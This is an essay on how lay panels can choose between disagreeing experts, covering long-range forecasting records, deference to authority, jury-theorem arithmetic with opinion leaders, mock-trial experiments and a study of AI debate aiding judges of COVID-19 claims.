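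Theorists have also studied cases where data are scarce. *Screening of Informed and Uninformed Experts* (Barreras and colleagues, 2019) describes a contract, based on competing forecasts, that only informed experts would accept. It needs only one outcome, but someone still has to wait for that outcome. *Testing Theories with Learnable and Predictive Representations* (Al-Najjar, Sandroni and colleagues, 2012) describes a test in which the expert must name a date by which she will know enough to make a sharp, checkable prediction. An ignorant expert can't manipulate this test, provided that the theories are of the kind statisticians normally use. The residents could ask both hydrologists for such a date. If one says three years and the other says forty, the residents learn something about how soon each could be shown to be wrong.

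### Forecasts from 1988 and 1997

Few studies have recorded probability forecasts and then scored them decades later. The best is *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024), which uses leftover questions from Tetlock's earlier project on expert political judgment.

In 1988 and 1997, forecasters estimated the probability that each country on a list would declare itself a nuclear power, backed by a test explosion, within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also forecast secessions and changes to national borders. Tetlock and colleagues chose these topics because they change slowly, which gives long-range forecasters a fair chance. They scored each forecast with the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). A perfect score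 is 0, and always answering 50 per cent scores 0.25.

| Topic | Specialists' average Brier score | Other forecasters' average Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear proliferation | 0.034 | 0.057 |
| Borders and secession | 0.097 | 0.092 |

The specialists were clearly better at forecasting proliferation. When they gave a country more than a 50 per cent chance of going nuclear, they were wrong 23 per cent of the time, compared with 45 per cent for the others, so they were not simply predicting proliferation more often. Specialist knowledge made no significant difference to forecasts about borders. Accuracy fell on both topics as the time horizon lengthened, but error grew about 2.5 times as fast on borders.

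The sample is small. There were 13 forecasters in 1988, including four proliferation specialists, and 34 in 1997, including eleven. They spent about a minute on each country and answered in steps of ten percentage points, and 65 per cent of their answers were zero. Only three countries on the lists became declared nuclear powers: India, Pakistan and North Korea. The statistical tests treat the countries and time periods as 126 separate cases, but a country that tests a bomb in year nine counts as a success at both 10 and 25 years. The paper presents the result as a proof of concept, which seems right to me.

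It still refutes the claim that nobody can forecast anything 25 years ahead. The contrast between the two topics matters more for the residents. The border specialists had also studied and published on their subject, but that didn't help them forecast it. Hydrologists may be more like the proliferation specialists, because an aquifer also changes slowly and the physics of seawater is better understood than the politics of nuclear weapons, but nobody has tested this.

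### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute began a much larger exercise, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, with 169 participants. Some were experts on threats such as nuclear war, pandemics and artificial intelligence. The others were superforecasters, people who had proved unusually accurate on questions that resolve within about two years. The institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that the median expert gave a 6 per cent chance of human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 1 per cent. For a catastrophe, defined as the death of at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, the medians were 20 per cent for experts and 9 per cent for superforecasters.

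Waiting until 2100 will do little to settle this dispute. If humanity survives, the odds will shift towards the superforecasters by a factor of just 0.99/0.94, or about 1.05, and if it doesn't, no one will be left to check the forecasts.

The organisers gave participants four months and paid them for accuracy and for persuading others. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views. They suggest that people looked for evidence to confirm what they already believed, and did so more freely when they ran little risk of being proved wrong. They note in support that the people most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run.

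In comments on the institute's announcement, some participants blamed the format, complaining that the discussion was in written threads, replies were slow, and many experts had dropped out. A follow-up study makes this less convincing. Ezra Karger of the institute describes it in an interview by Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. The study brought together 22 people who disagreed sharply about AI. The worried group put the risk by 2100 at about 25 per cent and the sceptical group at 0.1 per cent. They spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours each on the question, and Karger thinks they came to understand each other's arguments, but they barely converged.

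The tournament shows that months of well-informed argument can leave a long-run dispute unchanged, even when there is a cash reward for changing someone's mind. It doesn't show how a mini-public would respond, because the participants had firm opinions before they began and most residents have none about clay.

By 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute could score 38 of the 172 questions in a tournament on existential risk. According to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. But the typical individual in either group did not beat two simple rules: predicting no change and extending the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than the typical individual's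 forecasts.

Superforecasters and experts scored equally overall, but both made some large errors. Superforecasters had given a 2.3 per cent chance, and experts 8.6 per cent, to an AI system achieving a gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, when one did. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters assigned an average probability of 9.7 per cent to the outcomes that occurred, and experts assigned 24.6 per cent. Experts did worse than superforecasters on green technology. The experts' median forecast for the 2024 price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 a kilogram and the superforecasters' was $4.50, but the actual price was $7.50.

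In each case the experts expected faster change than the superforecasters did. They were closer to the truth when change was fast and further from it when change was slow. A novice who saw only the AI questions might have concluded that experts forecast technology better, and one who saw only the hydrogen question might have concluded the opposite.

### Who underestimated AI

AI progress is an unusual subject for forecasters because many of its questions have been resolved quickly. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and Todd estimates that what they expected in six months generally took six to eighteen.

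Todd includes his own missed forecasts. He predicted that AI would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94 per cent by September. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies had passed that figure by July. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median guess for when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics was about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026 and had solved hundreds of other open problems by October.

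This fits poorly with the advice to discount experts who have an interest in the answer. Company leaders had the most to gain from optimism, but their forecasts were the closest. The superforecasters were among the furthest off, despite having the best general record and no obvious stake.

But the evidence is weaker than the number of questions suggests. FrontierMath scores, coding scores and revenue all rise when AI improves quickly, so when it does, a person who always expects fast progress will do well on all of them. In the earlier calculation, these questions may be closer to one or two independent events than to a dozen. The conclusion also depends on which forecasts are examined. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecasts in its survey were mostly close, including one of 40 per cent for FrontierMath, where the actual score was 40.7.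 Some enthusiasts predicted faster progress than occurred. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, judged that measurable progress had run at about 65 per cent of the pace in their own scenario, an estimate later revised to about 75 per cent.

### Whether short-run accuracy carries over

There is little evidence that people who forecast well over two years also forecast well over fifty. If they do, the residents could test both hydrologists on next year's well readings and trust the winner about the distant future.

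In the study by Tetlock and colleagues, accuracy fell more slowly with distance on proliferation, where specialists had an edge over shorter periods, than on borders, where they had none. This is the most encouraging sign, but it compares only two topics. The forecasts of nuclear war in the same study are less encouraging. Proliferation specialists gave it an average chance of 5 per cent within ten years, and the other forecasters gave it 13. There was no nuclear war, so the specialists scored better, but they would have scored worse if one had broken out in that decade. Over fifty years the two groups' averages were 29 and 30 per cent, and over a hundred years they were 40 and 42. Even someone who trusted the specialists completely would learn almost nothing from differences that small.

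In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found no significant correlation between people's short-run accuracy and their estimates of long-run risk. Short-run skill may still be relevant, because 38 questions, many of them about unlikely events that didn't happen, are too few to rank individuals with confidence. But for now a novice can't use the accuracy rankings to decide whether the more worried or the less worried forecasters are right.

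People who agree about the next few years can still disagree about the century. The follow-up study looked for short-run questions whose answers would bring the camps closer together. Participants said how far they would change their minds about AI risk depending on whether various things happened by 2030. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the best single question would be expected to close only about one percentage point of a gap of roughly 25.

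Most questions in forecasting tournaments are also about what will happen, while the residents want to know what will happen if they allow more pumping, compared with what will happen if they don't. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that AI forecasters now match the best humans on ordinary questions, but that a test about a year earlier found them significantly worse on conditional ones. He says researchers still need to learn how far AI forecasters' skill carries over to other types of question.

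Short-run tests are most useful when they depend on the same mechanism as the long-run claim. Next year's well readings would probably not help, since both models fit the past thirty years. A pumping trial near the shore might help if the optimist's model predicts steady salt levels there and the pessimist's predicts a rise within two years. For some long-run disputes, nobody can think of such a test. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes good proxies for long-run outcomes as elusive, which is one reason researchers have looked for ways to score forecasts before the outcome is known.

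### Cluelessness

Someone will eventually be able to check whether seawater reaches the wells, but we may never be able to find out whether the region is better off overall, counting every effect on everyone for centuries. In *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000), the philosopher James Lenman argued that we have almost no idea about the total consequences of what we do. He imagined a bandit in ancient Germany who spares a pregnant woman, allowing her distant descendant Adolf Hitler to be born. Ordinary acts also affect who meets whom and when children are conceived, which changes which people exist later. What those people do has further effects, so the consequences we can foresee are a tiny part of the total.

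A natural reply is that the unforeseeable effects cancel out. Sparing someone might lead to a tyrant centuries later, but so might killing her, and we have no reason to think either more likely. Lenman did not think ignorance entitles us to treat the possibilities as equally probable. Hilary Greaves, in *Cluelessness* (2016), accepts the reply for simple cases such as helping someone across the road. She thinks it fails in cases of what she calls complex cluelessness, where we have specific reasons to expect large effects in both directions and no clear way to weigh them.

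Pumping could be such a case. Cheap water might let the towns grow, so more people would suffer if the wells turned salty. It might also make the region rich enough to afford a desalination plant. Further research may well add considerations on both sides without showing which side outweighs the other.

If Greaves is right, hydrologists and elected legislators are as clueless about the total effects as the bus driver is. The argument therefore gives no reason to take the decision away from the residents. It also makes premise 6 harder to defend, because a critic could not know that the residents' decisions will turn out worse in the very long run.

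Experts who cannot predict all the consequences of a decision may still be able to predict some of them. An astronomer can predict the eclipse of 2130 without knowing anything about who will be alive then. Similarly, a hydrologist may have good grounds for a claim about salt in a region's wells in fifty years, but none for a claim about whether the residents' great-grandchildren will be glad that the region pumped its groundwater.

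## Deferring to an expert and being persuaded by one

Residents who cannot tell which hydrologist is right still have to vote, and according to premise 4 they will follow whichever is more persuasive. Counting their votes can't confirm this, because people also side with an expert for reasons other than being persuaded.

### Four ways to side with an expert

Suppose the optimist gives a much more polished talk than the pessimist, and four of the residents then side with her.

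The bus driver sides with the optimist because the national geological survey has hired her for its own work. He didn't follow the discussion of clay, and he is deferring to her as an authority. If the survey had hired the pessimist instead, he would have sided with the pessimist, even if each expert's arguments had stayed the same. He would still have chosen the optimist if her arguments had been weaker.

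An argument convinced the dentist. The optimist pointed out that the pessimist's forecast assumes the towns will double in size, while the region's housing plan projects almost no growth. The dentist checked the plan and confirmed its projection. She would have accepted the point from anyone, in any tone of voice, and she would drop it if a newer plan had different figures.

A retired teacher, the only person Premise 4 describes, preferred the optimist because he liked the presentation, with its animated map and calm answers. He would have had no preference if he had read plain transcripts, and would have preferred the pessimist if actors had performed the two talks with the styles swapped.

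Before the first meeting, a shopkeeper who sells farm supplies already wanted more pumping, and she chose the expert who agreed with her. A questionnaire before the hearings would show that her opinion never changed. Another test could have the hydrologists swap conclusions but keep their credentials and manner. The shopkeeper would then switch experts to keep her opinion, while the bus driver and the teacher would follow their expert to the opposite conclusion. Kahan and colleagues used much the same test in their experiments on the credentials of climate experts, and many participants behaved like the shopkeeper.

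People mix these motives. Even the dentist defers to whoever wrote the housing plan. If a panel sides with the better speaker, all four explanations are possible, so to establish premise 4, a critic has to show that a different presentation would have changed the result.

### How much weight an expert's word deserves

The bus driver's deference may or may not be reasonable. The philosopher Linda Zagzebski argued in 2012 that when someone accepts an authority, the authority's belief should replace his own reasons, which he still has but no longer weighs. Her example is a motorist who stops at a red light because the law requires it, without weighing the law against being in a hurry. One way to justify such deference is to judge conscientiously that believing the authority is more likely to lead to the truth than working the matter out alone.

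The best-known argument for this view comes from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz. Suppose a resident answers yes-or-no questions correctly 60 per cent of the time, an expert does so 80 per cent of the time, and their errors are unrelated. They will disagree on 44 per cent of questions, and the expert will be right in 73 per cent of those disagreements. The resident can match her accuracy only by always following her, and if he sometimes overrules her because he feels strongly, he will usually make his record worse.

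Zagzebski also describes an experiment in which a light flashes green 75 per cent of the time and red otherwise. People tend to guess green 75 per cent of the time and are right about 62 per cent of the time. Rats choose green every time, so they are right 75 per cent of the time.

Lackey, in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, replies that a person can do better than the rats by following the expert except when she knows the expert is wrong. Even someone who always follows the expert need not set her own reasons aside, since she may treat the expert's word as evidence that outweighs them. Zagzebski allows that a patient whose doctor prescribes 4,000 pills an hour may stop regarding the doctor as an authority. Lackey points out that the patient can recognise the advice as absurd only by comparing it with what he already knows, which is the weighing that Zagzebski rules out. Lackey also objects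 that a cult member might conscientiously judge the cult's leader to be an authority, and Zagzebski would then have to call the member's beliefs rational.

Another of Lackey's objections, about authorities who disagree, matters most for the residents. On Zagzebski's view, an authority's word should replace all other reasons. If both hydrologists are authorities, each one's word should therefore replace the other's, and the residents have no way to choose. Comparing the support for each would mean weighing reasons, which the view rules out.

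Lackey would treat experts as advisers whose testimony is evidence. Courts already do this, since nobody tells jurors that one side's expert has settled the matter. Lackey thinks disagreement between experts can even help, because it gives the listener more evidence. Even if the residents cannot tell which hydrologist is right, they could also judge how clearly each one explains the dispute and how openly each responds to their concerns.

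If the residents follow this last suggestion, they risk making the teacher's mistake, because coaching can improve an expert's manner. Lackey also requires experts to be reliable, but the residents cannot tell which hydrologist is more reliable. Her account is a better guide to using testimony than to choosing between two experts who both explain themselves well.

Strong epistemic modesty is a third position, which Gregory Lewis defended in a 2018 public discussion with Habryka. He thinks people should adopt the beliefs an idealised consensus of experts would hold, and give their own impression no more weight than that of anyone else equally well informed. For example, if you think it is bin day but none of your neighbours has put the bins out, you are probably wrong. Zagzebski would have the bus driver give his own hunch about the aquifer no weight, while Lewis would have him count it as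 one hunch among many, but the difference is small in practice.

Oliver Habryka accepted much of this in principle but thought that people who try it naively will do badly. They have to decide who counts as an expert, they may fail to notice when they have become the expert themselves, and if everyone defers, mistakes can spread through the group. Deciding who counts is hard. Lewis noted that philosophers in general lean towards atheism, while philosophers of religion lean towards belief in God, at least in the United States. He admitted that people can adjust how much weight they give each group of experts until they get the answer they wanted.

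The shopkeeper could use this trick to pass for modest. One safeguard is to ask her which experts she would trust before she learns what they concluded. If she learned that hydrologists were evenly divided, she would have to put the probability near one half to be modest, however strongly she felt about pumping.

### When it is sensible to resist a good argument

Scott Alexander argues in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2013, reposted 2019) that following good arguments can be a mistake. The dentist changed her mind when she heard a good argument, so she may not be the model overseer she seems to be.

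When he was young, Alexander read Immanuel Velikovsky's work of pseudohistory, *Ages in Chaos*, and thought it obviously correct. Then he read the rebuttals, which seemed so devastating that he couldn't believe he had been fooled. The replies to the rebuttals convinced him too, and he kept changing his mind for several more rounds. He stopped after reading other cranks. Some were almost as convincing as Velikovsky, but their theories contradicted one another. The story of Noah's Flood could not be a memory of both the fall of Atlantis and a change in the Earth's orbit. He concluded that he was gullible about ancient history, and decided to accept what professors of archaeology say and ignore arguments against it, however good they sound.

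This policy follows from Bayes' rule. If false arguments in some field convince Alexander as often as true ones, his being convinced has a likelihood ratio of 1, and he should keep the odds he started with. He limits the policy to fields that he knows little about and that are notorious for deceptive arguments. He thinks people with less education have reason to use it more widely, because so many others could out-argue them.

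Alexander accepts that learning to resist arguments has a drawback. People who never learn to do this are more likely to fall for quack medicine or even be drawn into terrorism, but he thinks only they can discover that a basic, accepted belief is wrong.

His essay weakens premise 4, because a person who knows he can't assess the arguments may refuse to be persuaded by any of them. But Alexander had a near-unanimous profession to rely on. If the two hydrologists disagree and a resident ignores both, he keeps whatever he believed when he arrived. We can then tell him from the shopkeeper only by finding out whether a survey of other hydrologists would change his mind. And if he ignores every argument, he will also ignore the dentist's point about the housing plan, which he could have checked.

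The residents can test whether they are in Alexander's position by reading each hydrologist's best reply to the other, in turn. If they change sides every time, their being convinced is weak evidence that either hydrologist is right.

### What following does to a panel

A rule that is sensible for each member can still be bad for the panel. Suppose the panel has 101 members, each right 60 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent. The panel decides by majority, so it is right if at least 51 members are. The probability of this is

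Σ (k = 51 to 101) C(101, k) × 0.6^k × 0.4^(101 − k) ≈ 0.98

where C(101, k) is the number of ways to choose k members out of 101. The majority is right about 98 per cent of the time, although no member does better than 60. This is an instance of the jury theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. If every voter is more likely right than wrong, equally accurate and independent of the others, a larger group is more accurate, and its accuracy approaches certainty as it grows.

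Now suppose that ten members copy an opinion leader, who has no vote and is also right 60 per cent of the time. When the leader is right, the panel needs only 41 correct votes from the other 91 members and almost always gets them. When the leader is wrong, it needs 51 of those 91 and gets them about 81 per cent of the time. Overall, the panel is right about 92 per cent of the time.

With 30 followers, whenever the leader is wrong, the panel needs 51 of the remaining 71 members to be right, but on average only about 43 are. The panel reaches the right answer in just 3 per cent of those cases, and its overall accuracy falls to about 61 per cent. If everyone follows the leader, the panel is exactly as accurate as the leader.

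The damage rises steeply between ten and 30 followers because there is a threshold in that range. *To Lead or to be Led* (Karge, Burkhardt and colleagues, 2024) derives this threshold for a more general voting model. When the leader is wrong and a fraction π of the members follow, the share of correct votes is 0.6(1 − π), which falls below one half once π exceeds one sixth, or about 17 members out of 101. Enlarging the panel brings its accuracy closer to 100% if π is below the threshold, but only closer to the leader's accuracy if π is above it.

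An observer could easily miss a leader's influence on how members vote, because the votes may be only weakly correlated. *Bridging Dependence* (Karge 2026) shows that if the leader is as accurate as the members, and each member follows the leader with probability π, the correlation between any two members' votes is π². When members follow 30 per cent of the time, the correlation is only 0.09.

### When following helps

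Following a leader is more useful when the leader knows more than the members do. The table gives the accuracy of the same panel with two different leaders. Members who don't follow are still right 60 per cent of the time.

| Members who follow | Leader right 60% of the time | Leader right 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98% | 98% |
| 10 | 92% | 99% |
| 30 | 61% | 95% |
| 101 | 60% | 95% |

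If every member follows the leader, the panel becomes more accurate only if she is more accurate than the majority would have been had members judged independently. That majority would have been right 98 per cent of the time here, so a leader who is right 95 per cent of the time makes the panel less accurate if everyone follows her, but slightly more accurate if only ten members do.

Bayes' rule explains the difference. The opinion of an expert who is right 95 per cent of the time multiplies the odds by 0.95/0.05, or 19, while that of a member who is right 60 per cent of the time multiplies them by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. The expert's opinion should therefore count about as much as those of seven independent members who agree. If ten members follow her, her opinion gets roughly the weight it deserves, but if 30 do, it gets far too much. A leader who is right only 60 per cent of the time deserves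 the weight of a single member.

Following an expert helps more on hard questions. If each member is right only 52 per cent of the time, a majority vote of 101 independent members is right about 66 per cent of the time, so the panel would do better if every member followed an expert who is right 80 per cent of the time. The residents may well be this close to chance on the question about the clay.

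A group's accuracy also depends on how many leaders its members follow. Goodin and Spiekermann, in *Following Leaders*, a chapter of their book on the jury theorem, find that a single strong leader of limited competence often reduces accuracy severely. Uncorrelated leaders can be fairly harmless if there are many of them and they are reasonably competent. Many local leaders can also offset a few big ones. If the 30 followers in the example split into ten groups of three, and each group copies a different, independent leader who is right 60 per cent of the time, the panel's accuracy rises from 61 to about 95 per cent.

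Braha and de Aguiar (2026) simulated a similar effect in *Majority Correctness in Social Networks*. Voters with no information of their own repeatedly copied or opposed people they met, including a few committed leaders who never changed their minds. Majorities were less accurate in networks with a few highly connected members than in networks where people mostly dealt with their neighbours. The model leaves out the exchange of reasons and evidence, which is the main purpose of a mini-public's discussions.

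### Whether the members are independent

Estlund (1994), in *Opinion Leaders, Independence, and Condorcet's Jury Theorem*, showed that the jury theorem can still apply when voters share an opinion leader, contrary to what some theorists had assumed. The theorem requires only that one voter's being right does not make another more likely to be right, and voters can meet this requirement even if they often agree with the same leader.

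In Estlund's example, the leader is right 80 per cent of the time. Two voters each agree with the leader 60 per cent of the time and are each right 60 per cent of the time. They are both right 36 per cent of the time, as independence requires. Voters who ignore the leader are right only 55 per cent of the time, so deference can make voters more accurate while leaving them independent. The example is rather contrived, because the two voters always vote the same way when the leader is wrong and agree less often than chance when the leader is right, and these two effects cancel out.

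Estlund's treatment of partial deference is more useful in practice. A reader might follow the editorials of the *New York Times* on seven questions out of ten, believing that he can tell when they are mistaken. If the editorials are right 70 per cent of the time and he is no better than random at choosing the exceptions, he will be right only 58 per cent of the time. To remain independent of other readers who do the same, he would have to be right at least 70 per cent of the time, so he must know something about when the newspaper is wrong. Lackey's exception to Raz's argument depends on the same condition, since overruling an expert helps only if one can pick the right occasions.

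Even residents who follow nobody and vote in secret are not fully independent. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), Dietrich and Spiekermann explain that shared causes are enough to make people's errors coincide. All the residents sit in the same hot room, hear the same two hydrologists and read the same material, so if that evidence is misleading, it will tend to mislead them all.

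We could assume instead that members are independent once we take the shared evidence as given. But then we can't assume that each member is more likely to be right than wrong in every case, because some evidence is misleading. Suppose the evidence is good three quarters of the time, when each member has a 70 per cent chance of being right, and misleading the rest of the time, when each has a 30 per cent chance. Each member is still right 60 per cent of the time. But in a large group, the majority is almost always right when the evidence is good and almost always wrong when it is misleading, so it is right only about 75 per cent of the time. Adding more members would barely change this. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) proved a version of the theorem for such cases, in which large groups remain fallible but still do better than small ones. They argue that this version also restores the importance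 of deliberation and education, which seem unnecessary in Condorcet's version because numbers alone are enough.

The correction also weakens the case against deference. If an independent-minded panel would be right only 75 per cent of the time, all its members would do better to follow an expert who is right 80 per cent of the time. But to be more accurate than the panel, the expert would need evidence or understanding that the panel lacks. Both hydrologists base their models on the same thirty years of well readings, and if those readings are misleading, they may have misled the hydrologists as well as the panel.

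## Is the more persuasive expert more often right?

Following the more persuasive expert does no harm if she is also more likely to be right. The arithmetic for premise 5 used an invented value of 0.55 for *q*, the probability that the more persuasive of two experts is right. To estimate *q*, researchers need questions that they can answer and their listeners can't. Some have instead varied an expert's credentials while keeping the evidence the same, or added a flaw to the evidence to see whether listeners notice it.

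### Mock trials

Cooper, Bennett and Sukel (1996), in *Complex Scientific Testimony*, showed 54 adults from the Princeton area an hour-long video of a fictional trial. A worker claimed that PCBs, a group of industrial chemicals, had given him cancer, and one scientist testified for each side. The worker's expert gave the same evidence in every version of the video, but in either plain words or jargon such as "hepatomegaly". He was also either a much-published professor with degrees from famous universities or a less published one with degrees from obscure colleges.

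When the expert used jargon, 91 per cent of jurors found for the worker if the expert's credentials were strong, and 64 per cent did if they were weaker. When he used plain words, 64 per cent found for the worker if his credentials were strong and 83 per cent if they were weaker, but this difference was not statistically significant. Jurors who heard the jargon put the probability that PCBs had caused the cancer at an average of 96 per cent when the credentials were strong and 49 per cent when they were weaker.

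The groups were tiny, with the 91 and 64 per cent corresponding to about 11 of 12 jurors and 10 of 16. By Fisher's exact test, a gap at least that large would occur about 18 per cent of the time if credentials made no difference, although the paper gives a p-value of 0.001 for this comparison. The probability estimates are better evidence because they differed much more clearly.

This experiment supports premise 4 more than premise 5. It suggests that jurors who can't follow the testimony rely on the witness's credentials, but the case was invented, so nobody can say whether they reached the wrong verdict. Relying on credentials is also reasonable when the evidence is incomprehensible. The residents may rely on them less if the hydrologists speak plainly.

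Other experiments have tested whether jurors notice bad science. *I Spy with My Little Eye* (2010) describes one with 223 people eligible for jury service. They read about a child sexual abuse case in which the defence expert described his own study of witnesses' memory. Depending on the version, the study was sound, had no control group, mixed up two possible causes, or let the experimenter's expectations influence the results. Participants rated the evidence lower than in the sound version only when the control group was missing.

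Legal professionals did no better in similar experiments, which the psychologist Kovera reviews in the Association for Psychological Science's *Making Science Clear in Court*. Judges were as willing to admit a flawed study as a sound one. Ninety-five per cent of lawyers said they would try to exclude the testimony, and the quality of the research did not affect their answers.

In 1993, the US Supreme Court suggested that contrary evidence, such as testimony from an opposing expert, would protect jurors from bad science. Levett and Kovera tested this in 2008 with a written trial transcript. They varied the quality of the defence expert's research and whether the prosecution called no expert, one who gave standard testimony, or one who criticised the defence expert's methods. Jurors convicted more often when the prosecution had an expert, but the conviction rate did not depend on whether that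 expert criticised the methods or whether the defence expert's research was sound.

The opposing expert made jurors more sceptical but no better at telling sound studies from flawed ones. Suppose jurors accept 70 per cent of sound studies and 60 per cent of flawed ones. An opposing expert who made them more discerning might leave the first figure at 70 and cut the second to 30. One who only made them more sceptical might cut the figures to 50 and 40, so that they rejected more good science as well as more bad. Levett (2005), in *Evaluating and improving the opposing expert safeguard against junk science*, ran three studies with other cases and materials and also found general scepticism.

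There are exceptions. Kovera's article for the Association for Psychological Science describes an experiment in which jurors became more discerning when the opposing expert used a visual demonstration to show them a study's flaws and explain why those flaws undermined its conclusion. Cross-examination by a scientifically informed lawyer helped jurors recognise a missing control group, but not an unreliable psychological test.

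Jurors who become sceptical of both experts are not simply following the more persuasive one, so general scepticism is evidence against premise 4.

### Fame and accuracy

Mock trials can't show whether persuasive experts make worse predictions, because nobody checks the predictions afterwards. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Philip Tetlock checked the predictions of 284 people who earned their living by commenting or advising on politics and economics. They made tens of thousands of probability forecasts over about two decades. On average they did little better than chance, and worse than simple statistical rules that extended past trends.

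The experts' style of reasoning predicted their accuracy better than their politics or qualifications did. Using terms from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, Tetlock distinguished hedgehogs, who explained most events with one big idea, from foxes, who combined many partial explanations and readily allowed for exceptions. Foxes were more accurate and better calibrated. Hedgehogs did worst on long-range forecasts about their own speciality.

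Experts whom journalists often consulted were also more overconfident and less accurate than their lesser-known colleagues. Tetlock thought this was because hedgehogs can offer a simple, confident story, while foxes add qualifications that make dull television.

This is the best evidence here that *q* could fall below one half, which would make following the more persuasive expert worse than tossing a coin. But it concerns fame, and an expert who appeals to television producers may be less persuasive when a panel can question her all afternoon. The residents should worry most about this finding if the organisers choose speakers from well-known experts. They could also look for a fox's habits, such as volunteering the best evidence against her own view, but an expert who knew they were doing this could easily imitate them.

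### Rival experts who know the answer

Boudreau and McCubbins (2009), in *Competition in the Courtroom*, used math problems with known answers. Before each problem, they picked two students at random to act as experts and showed them the correct answer. One expert earned 50 cents for every other student who got the problem right, and the other earned 50 cents for every student who got it wrong. The other students knew that the experts had opposite interests, but not which expert had which. They had 60 seconds to choose between two answers or leave the problem blank, and they gained 50 cents for a right answer and lost 50 cents for a wrong one.

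The table gives estimated earnings in cents per problem. A student who answers every problem and earns an average of 7 cents is right 57 per cent of the time, and one who earns 27 cents is right 77 per cent of the time. Weaker students scored below the group's median on a standard mathematics test, though some had still outscored 87 per cent of test-takers nationally.

| What students heard | Weaker students | Stronger students | Easy problems | Hard problems |
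|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9 | 16 | 29 | 2 |
| Each expert's answer | 7 | 19 | 25 | 13 |
| Answers, reasons and replies | 27 | 34 | 45 | 12 |
| Answers, with a $1 penalty for lying | 28 | 32 | 44 | 36 |
| Answers, with a 50% chance that organisers corrected any lies | 32 | 29 | 50 | −9 |

The experts' conflicting answers alone did not help the weaker students. These students did much better when the experts also gave reasons and could reply to each other, and their gap with the stronger students was no longer statistically significant. This is evidence for Goldman's idea that novices can learn from watching experts argue.

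But on hard problems, students did no better when the experts gave reasons than when they gave only answers. Boudreau and McCubbins suggest that the students couldn't follow the arguments, or that the experts just accused each other of lying. The dispute over the clay is surely more like a hard problem than an easy one.

The $1 penalty helped a great deal on hard problems, even though an expert could gain up to $5.50 by fooling everyone. But it helps only against experts who know the truth and are tempted to hide it, so it would do nothing about a hydrologist who sincerely believes a mistaken model. With a chance of correction but no penalty, students did worse and lost money on hard problems. They may have trusted false statements because they knew someone might have checked them.

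### Debates about COVID-19 claims

The mathematics students had no stake in which answer was true, but many overseers already have firm opinions. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 Americans, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half sceptical of those views. Participants judged whether specific claims were true, such as one about how well homemade cloth masks work compared with surgical ones. Experts had already checked the claims against journal articles.

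In some sessions, two copies of the AI model GPT-4o argued opposite sides over three rounds, and the judge could question either. In others, a single copy argued for one answer, which was right about half the time. There were 448 sessions of each kind, lasting about 11 minutes on average. The table shows the percentage of correct answers before and after each session.

| Judges' prior views | Two-sided debate | One adviser |
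|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2 → 71.1 | 63.4 → 55.9 |
| Sceptical | 62.0 → 69.0 | 59.3 → 64.3 |

Debate helped both groups about equally. Hearing one adviser made the mainstream judges less accurate and the sceptical judges more accurate. Among sceptical judges, the final gap between the two methods was not statistically significant, so debate's clear advantage over one adviser comes from the mainstream group.

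The published percentages also give a rough estimate of *q*. Judges changed their answers in 117 debate sessions, and the new answer was correct in 74 of them (63 per cent). Judges with one adviser changed their answers more often, in 164 sessions, but only about half of the new answers (48 per cent) were correct.

The gap is larger if we allow for what the judges believed at the start. In debates, 45 per cent of the judges who began against the true side switched to it, while 15 per cent of those who began against the false side switched to that. When a single adviser argued against the judge's initial view, 75 per cent of judges switched if the adviser was correct and 51 per cent if the adviser was incorrect. By Bayes' rule, a switch should multiply the odds in favour of the new answer by about 3 after a debate, but only by about 1.5 after one opposing adviser.

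Debate also improved the judges' calibration. If we treat their stated confidence as the probability that they were right, their Brier score was 0.231 after a debate and 0.335 after one adviser. Judges who heard one adviser would have scored better by always stating 50 per cent confidence.

The weakness of a single adviser appears in other data too. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) analysed ten datasets in which people could accept or reject an AI system's advice on tasks such as medical diagnosis and detecting misinformation. People were not good enough at telling correct advice from incorrect. They would have been more accurate if they and the AI had judged independently and a second person had settled any disagreement.

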